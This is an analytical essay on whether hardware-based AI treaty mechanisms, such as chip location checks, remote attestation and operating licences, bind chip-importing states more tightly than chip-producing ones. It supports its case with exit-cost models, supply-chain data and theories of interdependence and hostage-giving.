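# Do Hardware-Based AI Commitments Bind Chip Importers More Than Chip Producers?

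## What a hardware-based commitment is, and who imports and produces AI chips

A hardware-based AI commitment is a promise by a state about how it will develop or use artificial intelligence, backed by functions built into the chips that AI systems run on. Researchers have proposed these commitments as a way to enforce an international agreement on AI, though no such agreement is yet in force. For example, a state might promise not to train any model above a certain size without approval. The chips in its data centres would then send evidence of where they are and how much computation they have done, or would stop working unless an authority kept renewing their permission to run.

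One claim about hardware-based AI agreements is that they would bind states that import their AI chips (the Gulf states, India, the countries of Southeast Asia) far more tightly than states that can make them. Suppose a Gulf state and a chip-making state sign the same treaty, and a few years later both withdraw. By then, both have filled their data centres with governed chips, which carry a control function operated by a treaty body or a foreign government. When the Gulf state withdraws, the treaty body lets the licences on its chips lapse, and chip makers in the remaining member states stop supplying it. It has no factory of its own to make replacements. The chip-making state may well lose its governed chips too, but its factories can start making chips without the control function. After a period of shortage, it again has compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems.

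Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come close to making the general claim that hardware-based commitments bind chip importers more than chip producers. They discuss a proposed type of AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor attached, which could verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. A state capable of independent chip production, they write, could still gradually leave an agreement that relies on these chips by going back to making chips without the controls, although the other parties would have time to react. In a footnote they add that no single state now has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. The footnote weakens their point about independent producers, and the strength of the general claim depends largely on how much.

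### Why a treaty might rest on chips

Promises about AI development are hard to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that some governments will see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement, so others will want a way to verify compliance. Inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Data and algorithms are even harder to control, because anyone with a copy can make another and send it abroad.

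*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute a suitable target for governance: outsiders can detect it, since large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity; a seller or a government can deny someone access to it; officials can count it; and a small number of firms dominate several steps of its supply. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

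Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to monitoring buildings, partly because secret data centres may be hard to find and partly because new training methods let many separate sites work together. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably show facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, but may miss smaller ones.

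A standing objection to basing a treaty on chips is that algorithms improve, so any given dangerous capability needs less and less compute. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help whoever has the most compute, so a treaty only has to govern the moving frontier. This is a fair answer if the worry is about the most powerful systems in existence. It is less convincing for a fixed danger, such as a model that can help a small group build a weapon, where Aarne and Petrie have to count on the leading states using their better systems for defence. Better algorithms would also make it easier for a state to leave the treaty, because losing most of its compute matters less if it can do more with the rest.

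### What the mechanisms do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware (low-level software stored on the device) or its server that reports on, verifies or limits how the owner uses the chip. Ordinary products already contain similar functions. For example, the iPhone uses one to keep unauthorised applications off the device, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

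The mechanisms that researchers propose for AI chips fall into three families.

- Reporting mechanisms send evidence of what and where a chip is. They include location verification, a rough check of position from the time the chip takes to answer a signed message, and remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and of the firmware it runs.
- Measuring mechanisms record how much computation a chip has done, or of what kind, and sign the record so that an outsider can trust it.
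- Limiting and disabling mechanisms restrict the chip itself, for instance by capping how many chips can work together, or by requiring an operating licence, a signed permission that runs out unless someone renews it.

These families differ greatly for a state that wants to leave. A chip that only reports or measures works just as well after withdrawal, and its owner simply stops passing on the results. Aarne and Petrie likewise point out that verification in general cannot physically prevent a violation, so it relies on some outside penalty, such as an end to further chip sales. With an operating licence, the chip shuts down or slows when the licence runs out, without the authority having to act.

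By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, six of eight proposals for, or studies of, international AI agreements include a disabling feature (a kill switch, a licence enforced by firmware, or both). These features are not ready for use against a determined state. CNAS cautions that commercial versions generally assume that no well-resourced attacker has physical access to the hardware, but a state leaving a treaty would be such an attacker.

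Much also depends on who controls the cryptographic keys that sign a chip's firmware or licences. If a chip-making state holds the keys alone, it can renew its own licences indefinitely and switch off everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie describe two other arrangements. In one, any change to the rules on the chips needs signatures from all or most of the participating states. In the other, licences remain valid as long as any one of several major states is willing to sign. Under the second arrangement, a small importer could leave the agreement and keep using its existing chips as long as one of those major states kept signing its licences.

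### Legal and practical bindingness

In law, a treaty can bind all its parties equally. Each signs the same text, with the same obligations and the same terms of withdrawal, and a state that leaves on those terms has broken nothing. What leaving costs is a separate matter. The exit cost of an agreement is what a state loses by leaving it, measured in usable compute. Bindingness, in the practical sense, is that loss as a share of the compute the state could have expected as a member. If a state expects *C* units of usable compute over some period inside the agreement and *D* units over the same period outside it, then

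exit cost = *C* − *D*, and bindingness = (*C* − *D*) / *C*.

A bindingness close to 1 means the state would lose nearly all its compute by leaving, while a value close to 0 means it would lose almost nothing, whatever the treaty says.

*D* depends on how many chips keep working after withdrawal, how many the state can make for itself, and how many it can buy from someone else. The mechanism and the key-holder determine how many keep working, and the state's own industry determines how many it can make. How many it can buy depends on who else has signed, since an importer could turn to a producer that never joined. The claim is therefore strongest when every producer joins and honours the agreement.

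Bindingness also depends on the length of the period considered. A single chip takes four to six months to produce and passes through more than 500 stages, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Even a state with every factory and machine in place would therefore wait months for its first ungoverned chip. If its governed chips stopped working during that wait, its bindingness over the first half-year could be as high as a Gulf state's, but the two would differ greatly over five years.

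A state that leaves an agreement might lose more than compute. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that stay in an agreement because a renewed race would expose both to a higher risk of catastrophe, and that reason applies equally to a state that makes its own chips. A bindingness near zero means that the hardware gives a state little reason to stay, but the state may have other reasons.

### Who holds the steps of chip supply

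An importer is a state that cannot replace its AI chips from its own production. A producer is a state that controls some or all of the steps needed to make them, so a state can be both. The table lists the main steps in the supply chain and the home country of each firm, which is not always where its factories are. It draws on Koopmanschap and Barten and on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

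| Step | What it involves | Leading firms | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out the circuits of the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Lithography machines | Building the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on silicon | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Making the logic dies, which do the calculating | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Making the stacked memory that feeds data to the logic dies | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
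| Advanced packaging | Joining logic and memory closely enough to work as one unit | TSMC | Taiwan |

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC for packaging at comparable scale or yield. No state covers the whole supply chain. The United States leads in design and has one of the three memory makers, but its designers send their chips to TSMC for fabrication and packaging. Taiwan makes the logic dies on Dutch machines and largely to American designs. The Netherlands controls a step that every frontier chipmaker needs, but it could not build an AI chip alone. By the definitions above, it is both a producer and an importer, as is every other state on the list to some extent.

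China is the most important of the intermediate cases. According to Evertiq (2025), an electronics trade publication, it has 24% of the world's wafer fabrication and 30% of assembly, testing and packaging, but only 6% of chip design and 3% of design software and licensed circuit blocks. These shares cover all kinds of chips, so they are weak evidence of how many advanced AI chips China could make if it had to. Trade in high-bandwidth memory is better evidence of China's dependence on imports. Chinese customers bought this memory from Samsung in large quantities until new American export controls effectively closed that market to them after December 2024, according to Epoch AI.

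According to a briefing reported by Evertiq, the industry's specialised stages are spread across more than 50 countries, and full national self-sufficiency is virtually out of reach without massive investment and many years of coordination. The Gulf states, India and Southeast Asia hold none of the steps in the table, so they are likely to remain importers for a long time. A country that assembles or tests ordinary chips is still an importer in this sense if it cannot replace the AI chips in its data centres.

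Controlling part of the supply chain gives a state leverage over others more readily than it gives independence. The Netherlands can make it harder for any other state to leave a treaty by refusing to sell or service lithography machines, but leaving would also be hard for the Netherlands unless Taiwan and the United States kept supplying it. The United States is in the same position on a larger scale. If it left while Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stayed in and enforced the treaty, American firms could still design chips but would have very few places to get them made. If all four left together, they would take nearly the whole chain with them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the dominant firms are mostly in countries allied with the United States, so the party that can leave easily may be a bloc.

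### What the claim does and does not say

The claim is that a hardware-based commitment binds a state less the more of the chip supply chain it controls, and that it strongly binds a state that controls none of the steps. "Binds" here refers to how hard it would be for a state to leave. The claim does not imply that importers have heavier legal duties, or that binding them tightly is fair or even useful. There is some reason to doubt that it is useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could verify each other's compliance, and they note that concentrating compute, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. On that view, a treaty could bind a dozen importers tightly and still fail because it only loosely bound the states running the largest AI projects.

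The claim also doesn't cover whether importers or producers are more likely to cheat, meaning to break the rules in secret while remaining a party. Among the evasions Aarne and Petrie consider, only a state that can make chips can secretly manufacture powerful ones without the control function. Any state that owns governed chips can physically tamper with them, or report them as lost and move them to a hidden site. An importer that would lose too much by leaving openly might find cheating more attractive for that reason, while a producer has more ways to cheat. How much each would lose by leaving does not by itself determine which of these factors matters more.

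## What the theory of exit costs predicts, with a worked example

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes two ways one state can depend on others. A state is sensitive to a change abroad if the change hurts it before it has had time to alter its policies. It is vulnerable if the change still hurts it after it has done what it can to adjust. Two countries might import the same share of their oil and suffer equally in the first months after a price rise. If only one can then switch to its own wells at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable.

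Any state whose data centres run on governed chips is sensitive to a cut-off, even if it has its own chip factories, but it is vulnerable only if it still lacks chips after several years of trying to make them or buy them elsewhere. The claim that hardware-based commitments bind importers more than producers is mainly about vulnerability.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Scholars in the liberal tradition, such as Keohane and Nye, have tended to expect dependence to be mutual. Keohane and Nye accept that the United States looks like the hub of many global networks, but they expect other hubs to develop and the imbalances to shrink. If the same happens with chips, importers should become less vulnerable as new suppliers appear.

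Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, expect the imbalances to last. They draw on research suggesting that a few hubs in large networks tend to end up with far more connections than the rest. A government with authority over a hub can use it against other states, either by collecting information from whatever passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or by cutting others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The reporting functions proposed for AI chips would give a key-holder something like a panopticon, and operating licences would give it a chokepoint.

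Owning a hub does not by itself let a government cut others off. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies, so long as they agree, have the legal power to use the messaging system for international bank transfers both to collect information and to exclude others. The United States can collect information from the internet without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from it. For chips, this implies that a government needs the legal power to order a firm to stop selling or to stop renewing licences, and that where several governments control different steps of the supply chain, a cut-off may last only as long as they agree. Farrell and Newman studied supply chains much less closely and cite only anecdotal evidence of similar processes there, but the concentration of advanced chipmaking in a few firms makes it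 plausible to extend their argument to chips.

A bank needs the messaging network every day, so exclusion hurts it immediately. An ordinary AI chip, however, keeps working for years after its maker stops selling to the owner, so an embargo cuts off only future chips. An operating licence makes installed chips depend on the key-holder as well. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a firmware update might be valid for three months, after which the chip would lock down unless its owner had installed another update or the participating states had extended the old one.

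### Hostages

Dependence can also help the state that accepts it by making its promises easier to believe. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) observes that promises and threats both tend to accompany irreversible, specialised investments. He reserves the term "credible commitments" for reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, as opposed to threats, by which one side tries to seize an advantage. He is writing about trade between firms, where one party can support its promise by giving the other a kind of hostage. Williamson (1985) argues in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that the parties to a contract protect it mainly through their own arrangements and only secondarily through the courts. States have even more reason to rely on their own arrangements, since no court can reliably force a state to keep a treaty.

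*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives a simple mathematical version. One party decides whether to trust another, which then decides whether to honour that trust. Suppose the trusted party would gain *g* by breaking its promise. Beforehand, it can hand over a hostage that it values at *K* and loses if it breaks the promise. A rational party keeps its promise if *K* is greater than *g*. The other party can see this, so it is willing to trust, and both end up better off than if they had not dealt with each other.

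In a hardware-based treaty, the hostage is whatever compute a state would lose by leaving. An importer that fills its data centres with governed chips hands over a large hostage. If it has no plans to leave, it risks little by doing this and proves its good faith. Raub notes that hostages can also serve as signals. A producer that fits its chips with the same functions but holds all the keys itself hands over no hostage, so other states learn little about its intentions.

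Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* recounts a medieval case in which a hostage failed to secure an agreement. King Stephen of England took the young son of a nobleman named John as a guarantee that John would keep his word. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could have more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to do it. The hostage failed because John cared less about his son than Stephen had assumed, and because Stephen was unwilling to harm the boy. A treaty body could face the same reluctance if switching off a country's chips would also shut down its hospitals or banks. Licences that expire by default make the threat somewhat more believable, because the treaty body only has to refrain from renewing them.

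Raub's condition also shows why a large exit cost may be unnecessary for some states and insufficient for others, since it has to be compared with the gain from leaving. Aarne and Petrie offer a way to think about that gain for two rival blocs. They set the value of staying in the agreement at 1. A bloc that leaves first gets a value *w* if it wins the renewed race, which it does with probability *q*, unless the race ends in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. They count both losing and catastrophe as 0. Staying is better if

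*w* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

With *w* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, a bloc stays as long as its chance of winning by leaving first is below about 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as the current balance (*w* = 2), the threshold falls to about 56%. Losing compute on exit would lower *q*, which would help keep a bloc in the agreement. But an importer with no leading AI developers has very little chance of winning such a race, whether or not its chips carry licences. It may have other reasons to leave, such as selling computing time to a state outside the treaty, but those gains are probably smaller. The hardware may therefore put the strongest constraint on the states with the least to gain from leaving.

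### A model of the loss on leaving

A small model can be used to compare importers and producers. It treats all chips as equally powerful and counts how many working chips a state has some years after it decides whether to stay or leave.

- *U* is the number of ungoverned chips the state already has.
- *G* is the number of governed chips it already has.
- *m* is the share of those governed chips that it loses on exit, from 0 (all keep working) to 1 (all stop).
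- *N* is the number of new chips it gets each year inside the treaty.
- *R* is the number it gets each year after leaving, from its own factories or from other suppliers.
- *T* is the number of years considered.

The two outcomes and the resulting bindingness are

staying = *U* + *G* + *N*·*T*

leaving = *U* + (1 − *m*)·*G* + *R*·*T*

bindingness = 1 − leaving / staying.

These two totals are the *C* and *D* in the earlier definition of bindingness. The inputs below are round, illustrative numbers, not estimates for real countries. The model leaves out chip ageing and any delay before replacement supply begins, but the effects of both omissions on the results are easy to work out.

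Suppose an importer has 500,000 governed chips, no ungoverned ones, and receives another 500,000 governed chips a year. If it stays in the treaty for two years, it will have 1.5 million. If it leaves now and nobody sells to it, it will have only its original 500,000, provided they still work, which is two-thirds less compute than it could have expected. If the key-holder can also disable the original chips, the importer loses all of its compute.

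The table compares this importer with a partial producer, which makes half as many chips as it would receive inside the treaty, and a full producer, which makes as many as it needs. Chip numbers are in millions, and *N* and *R* are yearly.

| Case | *U* | *G* | *N* | *R* | *m* | *T* | Staying | Leaving | Bindingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer, old chips keep working | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
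| Importer, old chips stop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Partial producer, governed chips keep working | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Partial producer, governed chips stop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Full producer with its own keys | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Full producer, others can disable its chips | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 33% |
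| The same, after four years | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| Full producer with its own keys, foreign factories refuse to serve it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 16 | 47% |

The first five rows support the claim that hardware-based commitments bind importers more than producers. When every party's chips contain the same disabling function, the importer loses everything, the partial producer loses half, and the full producer loses nothing because it holds its own keys.

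### How much of the loss comes from the chips themselves

In this model the exit cost simplifies to

exit cost = *m*·*G* + (*N* − *R*)·*T*.

The mechanism effect, *m*·*G*, is the number of installed chips that stop working. It exists only because the chips carry a function that someone else can use against their owner. The embargo effect, (*N* − *R*)·*T*, is the number of new chips that never arrive. It would be the same if the chips were ordinary and the producers refused to sell them.

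The importer loses 1.5 million chips, 1 million of them to the embargo effect, which ends its supply, and 500,000 to the mechanism effect. A treaty whose members agreed to sell chips only to each other would therefore bind the importer by 67% without any special hardware. Adding a function that could disable every installed chip would raise this to 100%. For the partial producer, the embargo effect accounts for 33 percentage points and the mechanism effect for 17.

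A model AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It relies on this embargo effect. Parties could buy chips from one another but could not sell them to states outside the treaty, and the drafters present access to chips as a positive incentive to join. Outside states could still rent computing time in the parties' data centres, under monitoring. That would reduce the loss for a state that wanted compute for ordinary purposes, although the drafters add that parties could also ban such rentals.

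The embargo's share of the importer's loss grows with the time since it left and with how fast it was buying chips. On the day it leaves, it has missed no deliveries, so the whole loss comes from the disabling mechanism. After one year the mechanism and the embargo account for 500,000 chips each, and after four years the embargo accounts for 80% of the loss. If the importer had already built most of its data centres and was buying only 100,000 chips a year, the mechanism would account for 71% of the loss after two years. The finding that the embargo matters more therefore holds for states that are still adding chips quickly. The mechanism matters more, at least for the first few years, if a state has a large installed stock and few new orders.

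Chip ageing makes the embargo matter even more relative to the mechanism. According to the notes to the model treaty, an AI chip has a useful life of only a few years. Suppose that every chip lasted exactly four years. An importer that left with all its chips working would have no working chips four years later, even if no one had disabled them. An embargo alone would then bind it completely, and the mechanism would only make the loss happen sooner. That could still matter if other states feared what the importer might do in the meantime, since four years is a long time in AI development.

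Over a long enough period, the size of the original stock stops mattering, and bindingness approaches 1 − *R*/*N*. This limit is 100% for the importer, 50% for the partial producer and 0% for a full producer, regardless of who holds the keys. A state's long-run freedom to leave depends on the ratio of its supply outside the treaty to its supply inside.

This makes the importer's position sensitive to any alternative source of chips. Suppose it could obtain 250,000 chips a year after leaving, half its previous deliveries. Its bindingness after two years would fall from 67% to 33% if its old chips kept working, and from 100% to 67% if they did not. One such source would be factories the importer had built while it was a member. The model treaty proposes stricter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment than on sales of chips because a state might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

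The assumption that *m* is either 0 or 1 is also a simplification. A departing state would probably try to break the controls on its chips and might succeed with some. If it freed half of its chips, the importer's bindingness would be 83%.

### When a treaty binds a producer too

The 0% result for the full producer depends on two assumptions, and changing either one alters it considerably. The first is that the producer holds its own keys. If a treaty body or a rival state can disable its governed chips, the producer loses 10 million of an expected 30 million after two years, or 33%. Its factories keep running, however, so the loss matters less each year. Bindingness falls to 20% by the fourth year and continues towards zero.

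The early loss is heavier than the model shows, because the model leaves out the delay before a producer can bring out ungoverned chips. If the first of these chips took half a year, the producer would have 15 million after two years instead of 20 million, and its bindingness would be 50% rather than 33%. Disabling a producer's chips could therefore deter it strongly if it expected the months after leaving to be decisive, for example because a rival would pull ahead in that time.

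The other assumption is that the producer can make its own chips. Suppose it designs them at home but relies on fabs (chip factories) abroad for most of its output, and those fabs stop serving it when it leaves. If its supply falls from 10 million to 3 million chips a year, it loses 47% after two years, even though it holds its own keys and every installed chip still works. This is more than it would lose from a disabling function alone if it could get new chips without delay. The loss grows to 56% after four years and approaches 70% in the long run. If the producer lost both its foreign fabs and its installed chips, its bindingness after two years would be 80%.

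The other states' control over factories constrains this kind of producer more durably than control over keys. No state has a full domestic supply chain, so a state that looks like a full producer on paper may behave more like the state in the last row of the table. The size of an embargo's effect on such a state would depend on real production figures and on whether the states with fabs acted together.

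By Raub's reasoning, a producer would let others hold keys to its chips if the trust this earned was worth more than the risk, for instance if it persuaded a rival to accept the same terms. If the rival did accept, both sides would have given hostages, which is closer to the reciprocal arrangement Williamson had in mind.

### The importer's exposure to the key-holder

The model so far measures what the importer loses if it breaks the bargain. The importer could lose just as much if it kept its promises and the key-holder did not. Raub illustrates the problem with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. If the prisoner confesses to some shameful act, the kidnapper can safely let him go, because the kidnapper could reveal the secret. But the kidnapper still knows the secret, and nothing in the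 arrangement stops him from demanding money for his silence.

An importer with licensed chips is in a similar position. The key-holder could refuse to renew the licences during a trade dispute, or demand a concession for renewing them. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence in terms of the bargaining advantage an actor can get from its position in a network. A key-holder would have such an advantage even if it never switched off a chip. Aarne and Petrie warn that short-lived permissions could let the states that sign them extract excessive concessions from everyone else. They are especially concerned about a state that secretly frees its own chips from the controls and then refuses to sign for the others.

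Farrell and Newman open with the May 2018 decision by the United States, the state at the hub, to withdraw from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimpose sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, and America's European allies protested. Because so much of the world's finance ran through the United States, it could leave the agreement and still impose heavy costs on others. A chip-making state that held the keys could do the same to importers that had kept every promise.

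A rational importer would weigh this risk before joining. Suppose the importer from the table has not yet accepted any governed chips, and could buy 1 million chips over two years from suppliers outside the treaty. If it joins instead and all goes well, it will have 1.5 million chips after the same period. Let *r* be the probability that the key-holder cuts it off unjustly soon after it joins. With licensed chips, a cut-off leaves it with no working chips, so its expected total is 1.5 × (1 − *r*) million, which is more than 1 million only if *r* is below one-third. If the chips have no disabling function, a cut-off ends deliveries but leaves the first 500,000 chips working, so the expected total is 1.5 − *r* million, and the importer would join at any risk below one-half.

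This calculation probably understates the importer's caution, because losing data centres that already run a country's services is likely to hurt more than never having built them. But if every producer has joined the treaty and none will sell to outsiders, which is also when the embargo effect is strongest, the importer can't get chips without joining. It would then gain compute by joining even if it thought an unjust cut-off fairly likely.

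Raub points out a related flaw in his simplest model. In it, a party will hand over a hostage of any value, because it knows that it will keep its word and get the hostage back. In real contracts, hostages are usually limited. An employer might require a worker who leaves early to repay part of the cost of training, but seldom a ruinous sum. One reason is that a party can lose its hostage by accident, without having done anything wrong. An importer might lose its compute because of a technical fault or a mistaken accusation of cheating. It could limit the damage by keeping part of its stock ungoverned. If half of the importer's original 500,000 chips were ungoverned, its bindingness after two years would be 83% instead of 100%, and a cut-off would leave it 250,000 chips to run essential services.

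It could also ask for guarantees in the design of the chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline ruleset, restrictive default rules that a chip would fall back on when its permission expired. The chip could still run small computations, and possibly models that the authorities had already confirmed to be safe, but it could not take part in advanced AI research. *m* would then be close to 0 for the importer's ordinary services and stay close to 1 for frontier training. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be technically very challenging in early versions, and they think major states would find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. An importer that mainly wants to run existing models would have less reason to object.

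Other guarantees weaken the treaty. If an importer's chips keep working after an unjust cut-off, they will generally also keep working after the importer breaks the agreement, unless someone both sides trust can tell the two situations apart. Removing the disabling function would protect the importer from losing its installed chips, but would reduce the importer's bindingness after two years from 100% to 67%. If 67% is enough to deter an importer from leaving, the disabling function mainly adds to the key-holder's power over that importer.

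## What engineering studies show about whom a chip can hold

How much compute a state loses by leaving depends partly on *m*, the share of its governed chips that stop working. Engineering studies indicate how high *m* could be in practice by showing how each mechanism works and how close it is to use. *m* is close to 0 for chips that only report on themselves and could be close to 1 for chips that need an operating licence. Companies already sell chips that can report on themselves, but licences that would hold up against a determined state are years away.

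### Location verification

A location check uses a server, called a landmark, at a known place. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the landmark sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 600 km, so the chip is no more than 300 km away. Checks from several landmarks can narrow the area.

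The method sets only an upper limit on the distance, and that limit is usually loose. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables seldom run straight, and network equipment adds delays. Officials therefore learn little from a slow reply, because the chip could be far away or nearby on a slow connection. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS is easier to fool and that its signals often can't get through data centre walls.

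Press coverage puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) takes that figure from Tech Times, which attributes it to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The original source is probably *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Tavenner presented in *Should We Track AI Chips?* in October 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for an American law on chip security, gives a looser figure of about 50 miles. A landmark would have to receive a reply within roughly 0.2 milliseconds to establish that a chip is within 20 miles, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. A check this accurate could confirm that a chip is in central India, but it might not distinguish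 a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia. It also can't show who is using the chip, which matters if the owner rents it out over the internet.

Location checks are cheap, although cost estimates vary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers might cost less.

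A state that leaves a treaty can stop its chips from answering location checks. The other members can then no longer locate them, but *m* is 0 for a location check on its own. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that the Action Fund supports, also separates locating a chip from disabling it. According to the Action Fund, the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning.

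Engineers could, however, combine the functions, so that the location check in effect became an operating licence. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip whenever nobody could verify its location. A state that blocked the checks would then lose the use of the chip, and *m* would rise towards 1.

### Remote attestation

Nvidia already offers both kinds of reporting in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres. According to a May 2026 technical post by Nvidia, customers install a small program, called an agent, on their servers. The agent collects data on power use, temperature, utilisation, hardware errors and the connections between chips, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It is read-only, so it can't change the settings of the machine it runs on. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it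 collects.

The post gives no accuracy for any location estimate. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official as saying the company's location software would time communication with servers that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud firms outside the United States to use the service, which then covered more than 100,000 chips. This is about 0.5% of the worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI.

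Nvidia's post also describes how the service carries out remote attestation.

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its current state, which Nvidia calls evidence.
2. The chip signs the evidence with a certificate stored on the device. The certificate's authority comes from Nvidia's "root of trust", the key material on which all its other signatures depend.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service.
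4. The service compares the evidence with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware.
5. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the customer sees on a dashboard. This happens daily or on demand.

Within Fleet Intelligence, only Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can send monitoring data but not signed evidence. Hopper chips are capable of attestation, though. The abstract of an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) traces the company's attestation system back to Hopper, where it supported confidential computing, which keeps data private even from whoever operates the machine.

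A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not which model the chip is training. Researchers hope to extend attestation so that a developer could prove facts about a training run, such as its total compute, without revealing the data or the model. Ansari considers this still a research problem, partly because confidential computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across many chips at once. That obstacle may be shrinking, since the talk in June 2026 also covered a version for whole racks of Vera Rubin chips and for groups of machines.

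A state that leaves the treaty would lose the certificate. Nvidia could refuse to check its evidence, or a treaty body could announce that it no longer accepted the results. The chips would keep computing because they don't need to pass the check to run, so *m* is again close to 0. A Gulf cloud company might lose foreign customers who insisted on attestation, but its own government could still use every chip.

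### Operating licences

Under an operating licence, a chip needs a key-holder's signature to keep working properly. In the most detailed design that Ansari reviews, by the researcher James Petrie, the chip holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as it works. To refill the allowance, the chip generates a random number, and the key-holder signs a licence for that number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence. The chip checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them. If no valid licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly.

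Petrie would put thousands of separate checking circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, on every chip. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small circuits would have enough room for strong protection against attack.

In a milder scheme from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, a chip whose licence expired would fall back to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari also describes this scheme. It would reduce compute nearly as much as switching the chip off. The importer with 500,000 governed chips would keep the equivalent of 5,000, and its bindingness after two years without new deliveries would be 99.7%. A fallback at 1% might still keep a hospital's software running, which would make the penalty somewhat easier to use.

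Some commercial products already use a weak form of this idea. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, and the RAND researchers cite them as a similar technology. Licences for AI chips are much less advanced. Transformer reports that after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company said they contained no kill switches. If that is true, *m* is 0 for the Nvidia chips now in importers' data centres, and only an embargo could take compute from an importer that owns its chips.

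The change to licensed chips would also be gradual. Suppose an importer replaced a quarter of its stock each year. If it left after the first year of replacement, only a quarter of its installed chips would stop working, so *m* would be 0.25. Its bindingness over the next two years would be 75%, compared with 67% for an embargo alone and 100% if all its chips needed licences.

### How ready the mechanisms are

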